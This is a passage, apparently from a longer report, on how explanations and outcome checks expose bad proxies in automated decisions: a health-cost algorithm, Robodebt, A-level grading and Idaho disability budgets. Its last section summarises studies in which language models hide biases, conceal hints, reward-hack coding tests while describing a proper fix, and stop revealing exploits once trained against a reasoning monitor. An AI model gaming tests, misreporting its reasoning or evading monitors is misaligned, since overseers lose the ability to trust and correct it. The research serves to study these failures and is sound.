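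A summary for patient A's programme might read, "Refused patients with at least 5 conditions and $4,000 of spending would all have got a place by spending another $2,250." This follows from the same formula as her own letter, but a hospital manager would probably find it harder to dismiss than the letter because it describes a whole group of ill people whom the programme turned away for spending too little.

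### Who is missing from the pool

People who got what they wanted rarely ask for an explanation, so a pool of volunteers may contain no one like patient B. Such a pool can also give a false picture of how illness relates to spending. The programme refuses someone with 5 conditions only if she spent less than $6,250, and someone with 8 conditions only if she spent less than $2,500. Among refused patients, those with the most conditions will therefore always have low spending. The sickest people in town will seem to get the least care, even if nearly everyone with 8 conditions spent a great deal and got a place. The same would happen in the free-care town. To avoid this mistake, an investigator needs to know how many patients with 8 conditions the programme admitted.

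Refused people also differ in how likely they are to ask. Suppose the programme refuses 800 patients who live near a clinic and 200 who live far away. If 20 percent of the nearby patients send in their letters but only 5 percent of the distant ones do, the pool will contain 160 nearby patients and 10 distant ones. Ten is far too few for a method like PreCoF; Goethals and colleagues left out the German Credit data because so few people in each group had a bad outcome. Patients who never applied, perhaps because they have no doctor to refer them, won't be in the pool.

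Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied what a group of users would need to check whether a provider's explanations are true. They assume the group has a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each. They consider explanations, such as those from LIME and Anchors, that describe how the model behaves in a small region around one person. To check one, the group needs cases of other people from the same region, to see whether the decisions about them fit the explanation.

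With many inputs, these regions become tiny. If each region contains one applicant in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 letters will include on average only one other person who can help check a given letter. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for typical modern systems, groups of users can never audit such explanations from decisions and letters alone, even if a charity coordinates them. They think someone with more access to the model must do the audit. Their result is much less of a problem for a formula with two inputs, like patient A's.

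For each case, a useful pool would contain:

- the decision, the score and the cut-off;
- the date and the version of the model, since letters from before and after a change can produce a pattern that neither version had;
- the data that the system used about the person;
- the explanation, with the method and scale behind it;
- facts that the system didn't use, such as distance from a clinic.

The collection of cases should include accepted people as well as refused ones, preferably from a random sample. An association can't draw such a sample itself, but a court or regulator may be able to order one. The expert in CK's case made a similar request for scores from the months before and after hers.

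### Collecting the records

European law gives the right of access to individuals, so researchers who want to combine many cases have to recruit people and guide each of them through a request. In a pilot study in the Netherlands, Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier (2021, *Amplifying Privacy*) instead asked participants to delegate the right to the researchers. They found that delegation helped both participants and researchers, although organisations' reactions to the requests varied by sector.

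Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used delegated requests on a much larger scale. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requested data from Uber on behalf of UK drivers. The pooled data covered 258 drivers and 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically answered a request with more than 40 disorganised files. Before the researchers received the data, software removed names and replaced each driver's number with a code that the non-profit, but not the researchers, could trace back to the driver.

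Uber doesn't show drivers what a passenger paid for a trip, so no driver could work out the company's share from the app. The pooled files showed that Uber's median share rose and drivers' hourly pay fell in the year after the company introduced a new pricing system. On some trips, Uber took as much as half the fare. The drivers were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for all drivers. This matters less for a comparison over time if the kind of driver who volunteered stayed much the same.

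Health records need even more care. A patient with a rare combination of conditions may be recognisable without her name, so an association may have to drop some useful details.

Trade secrecy is a harder problem, because pooled explanations are most useful when they reveal the system's decision rule. A few truthful letters were enough to work out the exchange rate in patient A's programme, so a company facing an organised group has good reason to make its answers less precise.

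The law may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that member states had agreed on a position on the proposed changes to the GDPR. That position now goes into negotiations. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it keeps the definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes. Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposed changes would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

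Even with good data, a group needs a way to use its findings. Experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) thought collective challenges, such as class actions, would be more effective than individual complaints against patterns of decisions, but felt this route was still underexplored in the EU.

### What explanations add to the decisions

Binns and colleagues found their patterns without explanations, and Zhou and Joachims's system-wide test also needed only the decisions and the facts of each case. So it is fair to ask whether collecting the letters is worth an association's effort.

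An investigator can learn something from just two decisions, without any explanations. Patient A's refusal and patient B's admission show that, under a linear rule, two conditions count for less than $5,000, so one counts for less than $2,500. Patient A's two counterfactuals narrowed this to between $1,125 and $2,250, and one more letter gave the exact figure. A few thousand decisions would give a very close estimate without any letters. The comparison by distance from a clinic doesn't really need explanations either, since the investigator could count the conditions of the refused patients in each group.

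Explanations save the most effort when there are few cases and many factors. For a linear rule, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri prove that one nearest counterfactual is enough to show whether a given factor matters, because the change it describes is proportional to the model's weights. This requires factors that can vary continuously, so it wouldn't work with whole conditions. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn the weights grows with the number of factors. Other kinds of explanation help less. In the worst case, Anchors provide no more information than the decisions alone, although they helped considerably in the paper's experiments.

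Explanations also help when a gap between groups seems to come from a factor the model doesn't use, as it did with the pupils' hobbies, or when a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. The horse model was right about most of the tagged photographs, so a list of its answers would have shown nothing odd. But all these advantages depend on the explanations being honest. Decisions are harder to fake than explanations, because people know whether they got the loan or the nurse.

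An access request may also reveal what a system predicts. The Uber files came from the company's own systems, and Binns and colleagues note that such data can reveal the categories and scores a company applies to people. If the hospital's files have a column headed "predicted cost, next 12 months", one patient's request could show that the system predicts cost, which no number of counterfactuals can establish.

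## Comparing decisions with real outcomes

If patient A finds that column heading in her files, she can prove that the programme predicts cost, but the hospital can correctly answer that sick people generally cost more. To show that the objective fails patients like her, someone has to compare the scores with *outcome data*, which are records, independent of the score, of what later happened to people. Researchers used such records to find the fault in a real algorithm much like the one in her programme.

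### Equal scores, unequal illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that helped a large academic hospital choose patients for extra care from dedicated nurses. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, American health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

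Outside researchers rarely get as much information as this team had. They had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and the insurance claims used to produce those scores. From the claims, the algorithm used age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The team also knew the label, which was total medical spending in the year after the claims, and had the patients' actual bills, diagnoses and test results for that year.

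They asked whether a given score meant the same level of illness in both groups. If R is the score, Y is an outcome such as the number of chronic conditions, and E means the average, the test is whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

At any given score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. They had more health conditions, and their blood tests and blood pressure readings showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The team then repeated the test with cost as the outcome.

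| Patients with equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Cost that year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost that year, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients' care cost only 3 or 4 percent more than that of white patients with the same score, but at the 97th percentile of scores Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions. This suggests that the problem was the label the model was trained to predict, which was cost. If the model had predicted cost badly for Black patients, their costs would have differed much more from those of white patients with the same score. A misplaced threshold can't explain the difference in illness either, because moving the threshold doesn't change how ill patients are at each score.

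The records showed that the remaining explanation was correct: less was spent on Black patients with the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill they were. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

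The team simulated a programme without this gap to measure the gap's effect on admissions. They replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used people's actual health, which isn't available to any algorithm in advance, so the 46.5 percent figure shows how large the gap was but isn't a prediction of what a better label would achieve.

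The researchers trained three models of their own on the same inputs, each to predict a different label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
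| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label almost doubled the proportion of Black patients among those scored highest. Someone comparing the three models only on the costs and conditions they captured might still have considered all of them acceptable.

Human review corrected very little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If doctors had picked at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. If they had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, it would have been 26.9 percent.

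### What a patient's own explanation would have said

Most patients below the cut-off probably never knew that software had scored them, so they wouldn't have known to ask for an explanation. If one of them, a Black woman with diabetes, had received a faithful explanation anyway, she might have learned that her score was low because she had few specialist procedures and low outpatient costs. The explanation wouldn't have mentioned race, since the algorithm didn't use it, and a white patient with identical claims would have received the same one. The fault appeared only when someone compared how ill the Black and white patients were.

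References to cost in the letter wouldn't have settled the matter, since the team's model of chronic conditions also used past costs.

Being told that the algorithm predicted cost would have helped her more, but it might not have been enough. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Experts knew both facts, yet the industry kept using cost. A patient who knew the label could have raised the right question, but only the hospital's records could show that the error was large and whom it harmed.

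### What happened to the algorithm

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers suggested keeping the inputs and the training process but replacing the label with an index that combined health and cost. The new label cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

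Obermeyer and colleagues planned further unpaid work with the manufacturer to bring a better label into a future version. The published trial used the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't establish which version hospitals later used. The study didn't name the product, but journalists identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. New York's insurance and health regulators then asked Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, to show that the product did not discriminate.

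Other developers are also tempted to use cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that many datasets include cost and that it needs no cleaning. Eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment on the findings.

### Robodebt and the missing sentence

The welfare system that Vredenburgh described is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for a whole year, so the scheme spread yearly income evenly over the fortnights. People could have found this bad proxy using only their own payslips.

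Suppose Vredenburgh's fruit picker earned her $26,000 at $2,000 a fortnight, then truthfully reported no income during her 13 fortnights on benefit. Because the scheme attributed $1,000 of income to each of those fortnights, she would appear to have hidden 13 × $1,000 = $13,000. The debt would be smaller, because benefits fall gradually as income rises. If each dollar above $100 a fortnight reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the scheme would calculate an overpayment of $450 per fortnight and a total debt of $5,850, although she owed nothing.

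An honest explanation would need only one sentence: "We assumed that you earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when you told us you had no work." She would know at once that the assumption was false, and she could prove it.

A counterfactual explanation might not have worked as well. Under the same rules, the agency could have truthfully written that she would have no debt if she had earned $2,600 or less that year. She had earned $26,000, so she might have checked that figure, found it correct and paid. To reveal the error, the explanation has to describe the step in which the agency replaced her real fortnightly income with an average.

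barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces a parliamentary committee's account of evidence that the actual letters were unclear and didn't explain how or why a debt had arisen. When people rang to ask, staff couldn't help. One person reported feeling "dejected, beaten, stomped on" and paying the full amount.

Some people still found the error. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about averaging in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". A tribunal also rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the government kept the scheme going until 2019.

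Many people could therefore expose the error in their own cases without stopping the scheme, because a tribunal win cancelled one person's debt but left the formula unchanged. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance decisions with wider implications, and that the agency bring significant cases to senior officials' attention.

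A class action eventually dealt with the cases together. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the government conceded it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. The government withdrew about $1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund about $751 million. Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved* puts the number of people affected at about 400,000.

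Data from many people eventually showed how badly the proxy worked. In a report for the Royal Commission, Whiteford found that almost nobody on income support had the steady earnings that averaging assumes. This explains why so many debts were wrong, but people could tell without his figures that a particular debt was wrong.

### A-level grades without exams

England cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Universities rely on these grades to admit students, so teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual, the exams regulator, used only the ranking. Its model used a school's results in previous years and its current pupils' earlier exam results to estimate the spread of grades the school should get, then assigned those grades in rank order.

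If the model allotted two As to a class of 20, for example, the third-ranked pupil could not get an A, however good her work was. She would have learned from an honest explanation that her work affected her grade only through her rank, and that her school's history largely determined the grade for each rank.

On 13 August, about 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Pupils noticed immediately, because they could compare their grades with their mock exam results and the grades on their university applications. After four days of protest, the government let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher.

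These comparisons did not prove that any one grade was wrong. Teachers can be too generous, and accepting all their grades produced far more top marks than in previous years. Nobody can check which pupils would have done better, since they never sat the exams. But people could dispute the objective without exam results, because Ofqual wanted grades to mean the same as in earlier years, a reasonable aim for a national system, while pupils expected a grade for their own work.

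Another problem was that Ofqual used teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, and top grades rose more in private schools than in state schools. This difference was visible only in the totals, so no pupil could have learned of it from an explanation of her own result.

### Idaho's disability budgets

A full explanation of Idaho's formula for care budgets left even a federal judge confused. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for care at home, paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In July 2011, it changed the software that calculates these budgets. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (Smith and Clifton, 2015), the appeal ruling in the resulting lawsuit, the starting amount fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The state added living situation as a factor and stopped counting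 the need for help with mobility.

Many budgets fell that autumn, and the notices gave the new figure but no reason for the cut. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants, adds that the state called its reasons trade secrets.

After the participants sued, the state offered to send everyone the complete calculation. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued until it reached her budget. This was a nearly perfect feature attribution because the amounts came from the formula itself.

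In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found the state's explanation of its budget cuts inadequate. One participant, K.S., had lost $8,668.41. Judge B. Lynn Winmill compared her calculations for the two years and couldn't determine why. Her needs seemed to be the same, but the form had changed, and the amounts may have changed too. He wanted the state to describe any changes in a person's circumstances and in the system. The state estimated that this would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and possibly a new database costing millions. A former assessor thought that listing the changes in a person's assessment would take 30 minutes or less.

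The cuts made people suspicious because they could compare their budgets with the previous year's. The software's faults emerged only when the lawsuit gave their lawyers access to the state's records and staff. According to the court's ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the state began with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build the model. Many of the rest had missing or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million. The usable records combined assessments of people's needs with the bills Medicaid had paid, so the model apparently learned what people needed from what the state had spent on them. If so, it used nearly the same proxy as the health-cost algorithm.

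The best evidence about results came from a review process that the state later abolished. Staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to get a review, so the share of all budgets that were too low was probably lower. The state itself estimated that the tool produced inadequate budgets for up to 10 or 15 percent of participants.

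The state replied that the average participant spent less than the authorised amount. But participants were not allowed to spend more than their budgets, so average spending would have been below the limit even if many budgets were far too small. The court observed that hundreds of people could get too little even if the average participant got enough. It held that the unreliable tool violated the participants' right to due process, and ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests.

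Replacing the tool has taken much longer than finding the fault. The state settled and chose another assessment, but the assessment's publisher refused to let participants see the manual. In a 2025 ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court held the state in contempt because it still had no new tool. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state was still choosing one in September 2025. In the meantime, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011.

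### When an explanation is enough

| Case | Proxy | What it replaced | Who could know the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Average income over a year | Income in a particular fortnight | The person herself |
| A-levels | The school's past results and the pupil's rank | The pupil's own achievement | Pupil and teachers in part, but nobody could know the exam result |
| Idaho | Apparently past spending | The care a person needs | The person, carers and doctors, for one person at a time |
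| Health-cost algorithm | Next year's spending | Illness compared with other patients | Someone with many patients' medical records |

An explanation can expose a bad proxy if the proxy replaces a fact that the affected person already knows. The welfare recipient knows whether she worked in March. She doesn't need to trust the agency or know anything about other recipients, because she can use her payslips to show that the agency is wrong.

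A patient knows how ill she feels, but admission to a programme for the sickest patients depends on how ill she is compared with everyone else, which she can't observe. Even if she could, one very sick patient with a low score might be an unlucky exception to a good rule. Finding out whether the proxy generally fails people like her requires comparing many patients.

Each Idaho participant could say that her budget didn't cover her care, and a carer or doctor could confirm it. But the state could treat every complaint as an exception, which is roughly what its appeal process did. Showing that the tool itself was unreliable required evidence about its results for many people.

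### How to check decisions against outcomes

Checking outcomes requires records that usually only the deployer has, but not access to the model's inner workings. The hospital could check patient A's programme in six steps.

1. **Choose the measure of the purpose before looking at any results.** If the programme is for the sickest patients, the measure could be blood tests or doctors' ratings of illness. It must not be the label or anything calculated from it.
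2. **Collect records for everyone who got a score**, including those refused. Each record should contain the score, the later value of the label, the measure of illness, and facts that might identify people whom the proxy fails, such as race, insurance and distance from a clinic.
3. **Compare illness at equal scores.** Sort patients into narrow bands by score and see whether, within each band, those who live far from a clinic are sicker than those who live nearby.
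4. **Compare the label at equal scores.** Repeat the comparison with actual spending in place of illness, and read the two results together using the table below.
5. **Compare the label at equal illness.** If distant patients cost less than equally ill patients who live nearby, the difference shows how far the proxy misleads.
6. **Try another label.** Train a new model on the same inputs, or just rank past patients by their measured illness, and count who would gain or lose a place.

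| Spending at equal scores | Illness at equal scores | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign of a fault affecting these groups |
| Same | Different | The forecasts are sound, but the label misrepresents illness in one group |
| Different | Different | The model forecasts badly for one group, and the label may be wrong too |
| Different | Same | Errors in the forecasts happen to cancel out a distorted label |

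The comparison needs enough patients in each band. Suppose the number of chronic conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 3. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of one condition, the hospital would need about 140 patients from each group, and for a gap of half a condition, more than 560.

Comparing groups will miss an objective that fails every group equally, so the hospital should also count how many of its sickest patients got into the programme. If the programme has 100 places and only 30 went to the 100 sickest patients, something is wrong even if every group was equally affected.

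Deployers don't always want to know how their system's decisions compare with real outcomes. Idaho had never checked how many people had inadequate budgets. Its programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly, but received legal advice to halt any testing during the lawsuit. A regulator or court may have to order the check. A patients' association could attempt a smaller check by pooling records, if enough members can supply both their scores and their test results.

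### What an outcome check can miss

Outcomes are often missing for people who were refused. The hospital still treats the people it refuses and can measure their illness, but a lender has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. Its records would be the same whether a tenth or half of the other 400 would have defaulted, but it would have turned away 360 good borrowers in the first case and 200 in the second.

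The most direct remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject. The lender will lose some money, but it will learn how many of them repay. It could also check whether rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those who found a loan elsewhere were probably the safer ones.

A decision can also change the outcome, as faster treatment did for the asthma patients. Extra nursing may make admitted patients look healthier than their scores suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several tests to rule out a large effect of this kind before relying on the health records.

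The outcome is often a proxy too. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed. If a patient has eight conditions but three are undiagnosed because she can't afford appointments, the hospital will count five. An outcome check based on diagnoses will therefore tend to understate the harm to people who get too little care, and could miss it completely. Blood tests are better evidence of how severe a disease is, but the hospital has results only for people who came in.

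Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, but some very sick patients may gain little from it. Even a perfect measure of illness therefore might not identify the patients who would benefit most. Testing the assumption would require comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme.

Finally, the hospital may dispute what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since these programmes are partly meant to save money. But they point out that the savings come mainly from preventing emergencies and hospital stays, while spending on other care, such as family doctors and help at home, rises. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would therefore have a good reason to try training its model to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. In the team's experiment,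 the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of the avoidable costs than the one trained on total cost, and its top group included about 50% more Black patients.

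## When a language model explains its own decision

Obermeyer's team could state the fault in the health-cost algorithm in a few words because the algorithm had a single label. Suppose patient A's hospital replaces its formula with a language model, a system like ChatGPT or Claude that reads and writes ordinary text. The staff write a page of admission rules. The model reads the rules and each patient's records, makes the decision and drafts the letter. Like the formula, it turns patient A down, but its letter gives her three polite paragraphs about her stable condition and low recent need for hospital care.

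If she now asks what the developers trained the system to predict, the answer is spread over several stages of training and the hospital's instructions, not given in a column heading. The company that built the model first trained it to continue text from a very large collection of documents. It then adjusted the model using rewards, which are scores for its answers. These can come from human raters, automatic tests, or a *reward model*, a second model that imitates the raters. The hospital then added its own instructions. Any of these can depart from the programme's purpose. For example, the instructions may tell the model to treat hospital visits as a sign of illness, or the rewards may have favoured answers that sound careful over answers that are right. The hospital can show patient A its instructions, but it has probably never seen the rewards.

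A method like LIME uses a fixed procedure to compute an explanation from the model. A language model writes an explanation of its own decision the way it writes everything else, and the same training shaped all of it. If raters preferred explanations that sounded sensible, the model will tend to write sensible-sounding ones, whether or not they reflect how it made the decision.

An explanation written after the decision can't have influenced it. Many current models also write *reasoning text*, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the decision because the model produces its answer partly from it. That makes reasoning text better evidence in principle than a later explanation, but it may leave out some of the factors that led to the decision.

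### Changing one input and reading the reasons

Researchers test a language model's explanation by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. They use this indirect test because nobody can look up the model's real reasons and compare them with the stated ones.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested language models on loans, job applications and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and approved the other, saying a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority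 religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of responses.

A language model read 30 of the applications for each task and suggested factors that might matter, so the researchers didn't have to guess which ones to test. For each factor, software then wrote two versions of many applications. Across seven models, the method found effects of gender, ethnicity, Spanish fluency and formal writing that the models didn't mention. The effects of gender and ethnicity on hiring were mostly 3 to 5 points, in favour of women and of applicants with names that sounded Black. Of the other combinations of factor and model in the results, 83 percent were excluded because the model did cite the factor.

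Neither applicant in the religion example could have found the problem from one letter, because high debt is a good reason to refuse a loan. Someone would have to compare both letters to see that the reason was a rationalization.

### Hints and flawed rewards

In a study published in 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, with and without a hint. Multiple-choice questions make it easier to control what influences an answer. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and a clue to what an automatic grader would accept. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity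 doesn't explain the omissions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the study's design and repeats it with more models.

The study also looked at what happens when training rewards the use of hints. Such a reward is a misspecified objective, because it encourages the model to use hints when the developers want it to work out the answer. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) made the models use the hints more, but their reasoning text mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. This is one of the most direct pieces of evidence on whether explanations reveal a wrong objective, and it is discouraging, because someone reading the models' reasoning would almost never have found out that they had learned to exploit a flaw in their reward.

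*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming. A model gets faulty code and some tests, and is rewarded if its corrected code passes them. It can pass by returning a table of the expected answers while its reasoning text describes a proper search for the bug. Someone who read only the reasoning would think the model had fixed the bug, although the table is obvious in the code.

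Developers could try to fix this by penalising models whose reasoning looks bad. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, an experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that this can backfire. They used one model to monitor another's reasoning. When they trained the monitored model too hard against what the monitor found, it kept exploiting its reward but stopped writing about it. If a regulator required developers to train models to give acceptable reasons, those reasons might therefore become less informative. The review also reports that Anthropic's study concluded that reading a model's reasoning can catch bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

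### How much the results depend on the test

Other studies have found much higher rates. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's rate had almost no relation to its size.

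Three such studies tested DeepSeek-R1. It mentioned the influence 39 percent of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8 percent in Young's. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59 percent, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. They also found some evidence that reward models make explanations less faithful. Young attributes the gap between his result and Anthropic's to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as a mention. When he used a different automatic method to classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall rate rose to 82.6 percent, and one model's rate rose from 68 to 99 percent. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's claim that its model is "90 percent faithful" unless the developer also describes the test.

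Models mentioned hints about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4 percent of the time, but hints about their own earlier answers only 35.5 percent of the time. If this carries over to real decisions, an explanation may be more likely to include an influence that looks suspicious than one that looks ordinary, as a bad proxy such as hospital visits usually does.

Young's most important result for patient A is that a simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Part of the gap may be due to the task, since the models were asked only to choose one of four options. But someone who is refused normally gets only the final text. If patient A can ask for one extra document, the reasoning text from her own case is a good choice, provided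 the hospital kept it.

### Counterfactuals that the model makes up

Patient A could also ask the language model what would have got her admitted. When the old formula decided her case, a computer searched for the answer and could check it. A language model that only writes a reply is predicting its own behaviour, and that prediction may be wrong.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how often language models can correctly identify what would change their own predictions. Seven models predicted whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had only two to four inputs, so the researchers could get a model's prediction for every possible combination and knew exactly where its answers changed. They asked each model to alter a case so that its prediction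 would flip, then submitted the altered case in a new conversation to check whether it did.

With no further instructions, the models nearly always gave a change that worked, but it was far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest house the task allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms and four floors, which is a correct answer but not useful to a seller. On average across all models and tasks, only 2.9 percent of the answers gave the smallest change that would have worked.

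When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite error and often suggested changes too small to flip the prediction. On the income task, the share of changes that flipped it fell from 97 to 36 percent. Patient A, for example, might be told that one more chronic condition would have got her in, and then be refused again after developing one. On every task, the models found the exact smallest change in less than 32 percent of cases. Rewording the request didn't help. The one model whose reasoning the researchers read didn't seem to be predicting its own answers, since it wrote about the decision-maker as if it were another system.

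These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The hospital can check the model's prediction by running it on the altered record before sending the letter, several times if the answers vary. A letter with an unchecked counterfactual is worse than the old letters, which were true even if selective.

### Evidence in favour of self-explanation

Tests with hints are designed to find failures, so they can make merely incomplete explanations seem worthless. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much explanations help, on the idea that someone who reads a faithful explanation of one case should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case.

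They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a real case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers reported the improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

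If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 percent. All 18 models' explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11 to 37 percent.

To test whether any sensible explanation would help, whoever wrote it, the researchers swapped in explanations by other models that had given the same answer. These helped too, but the gain from the models' own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack. But other models' explanations gave most of the same benefit, which fits the worry that much of an explanation is general good sense about the subject.

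Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women. The gain from explanations was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6 percent, and highest on diabetes, at 43 percent. A decision about who deserves a scarce place in a nursing programme probably shares features with both.

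People may benefit less than machines do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing an explanation of its answer to a related question raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers predicted correctly at first, then changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter. The study was small, and the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance, but critics of explanations fear exactly this combination of much higher confidence and hardly any gain in accuracy. AI judges improved far more, and they learned about as much from explanations written after the answer as from step-by-step reasoning.

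Even a gain of 100 percent wouldn't reveal a model's objective, just as the full formula for patient A's old programme didn't reveal that programme's objective. A high gain is useful to someone who wants to predict what the model will do next, but it is little evidence of whether the model is pursuing the right objective.

### Searching for an objective that someone planted

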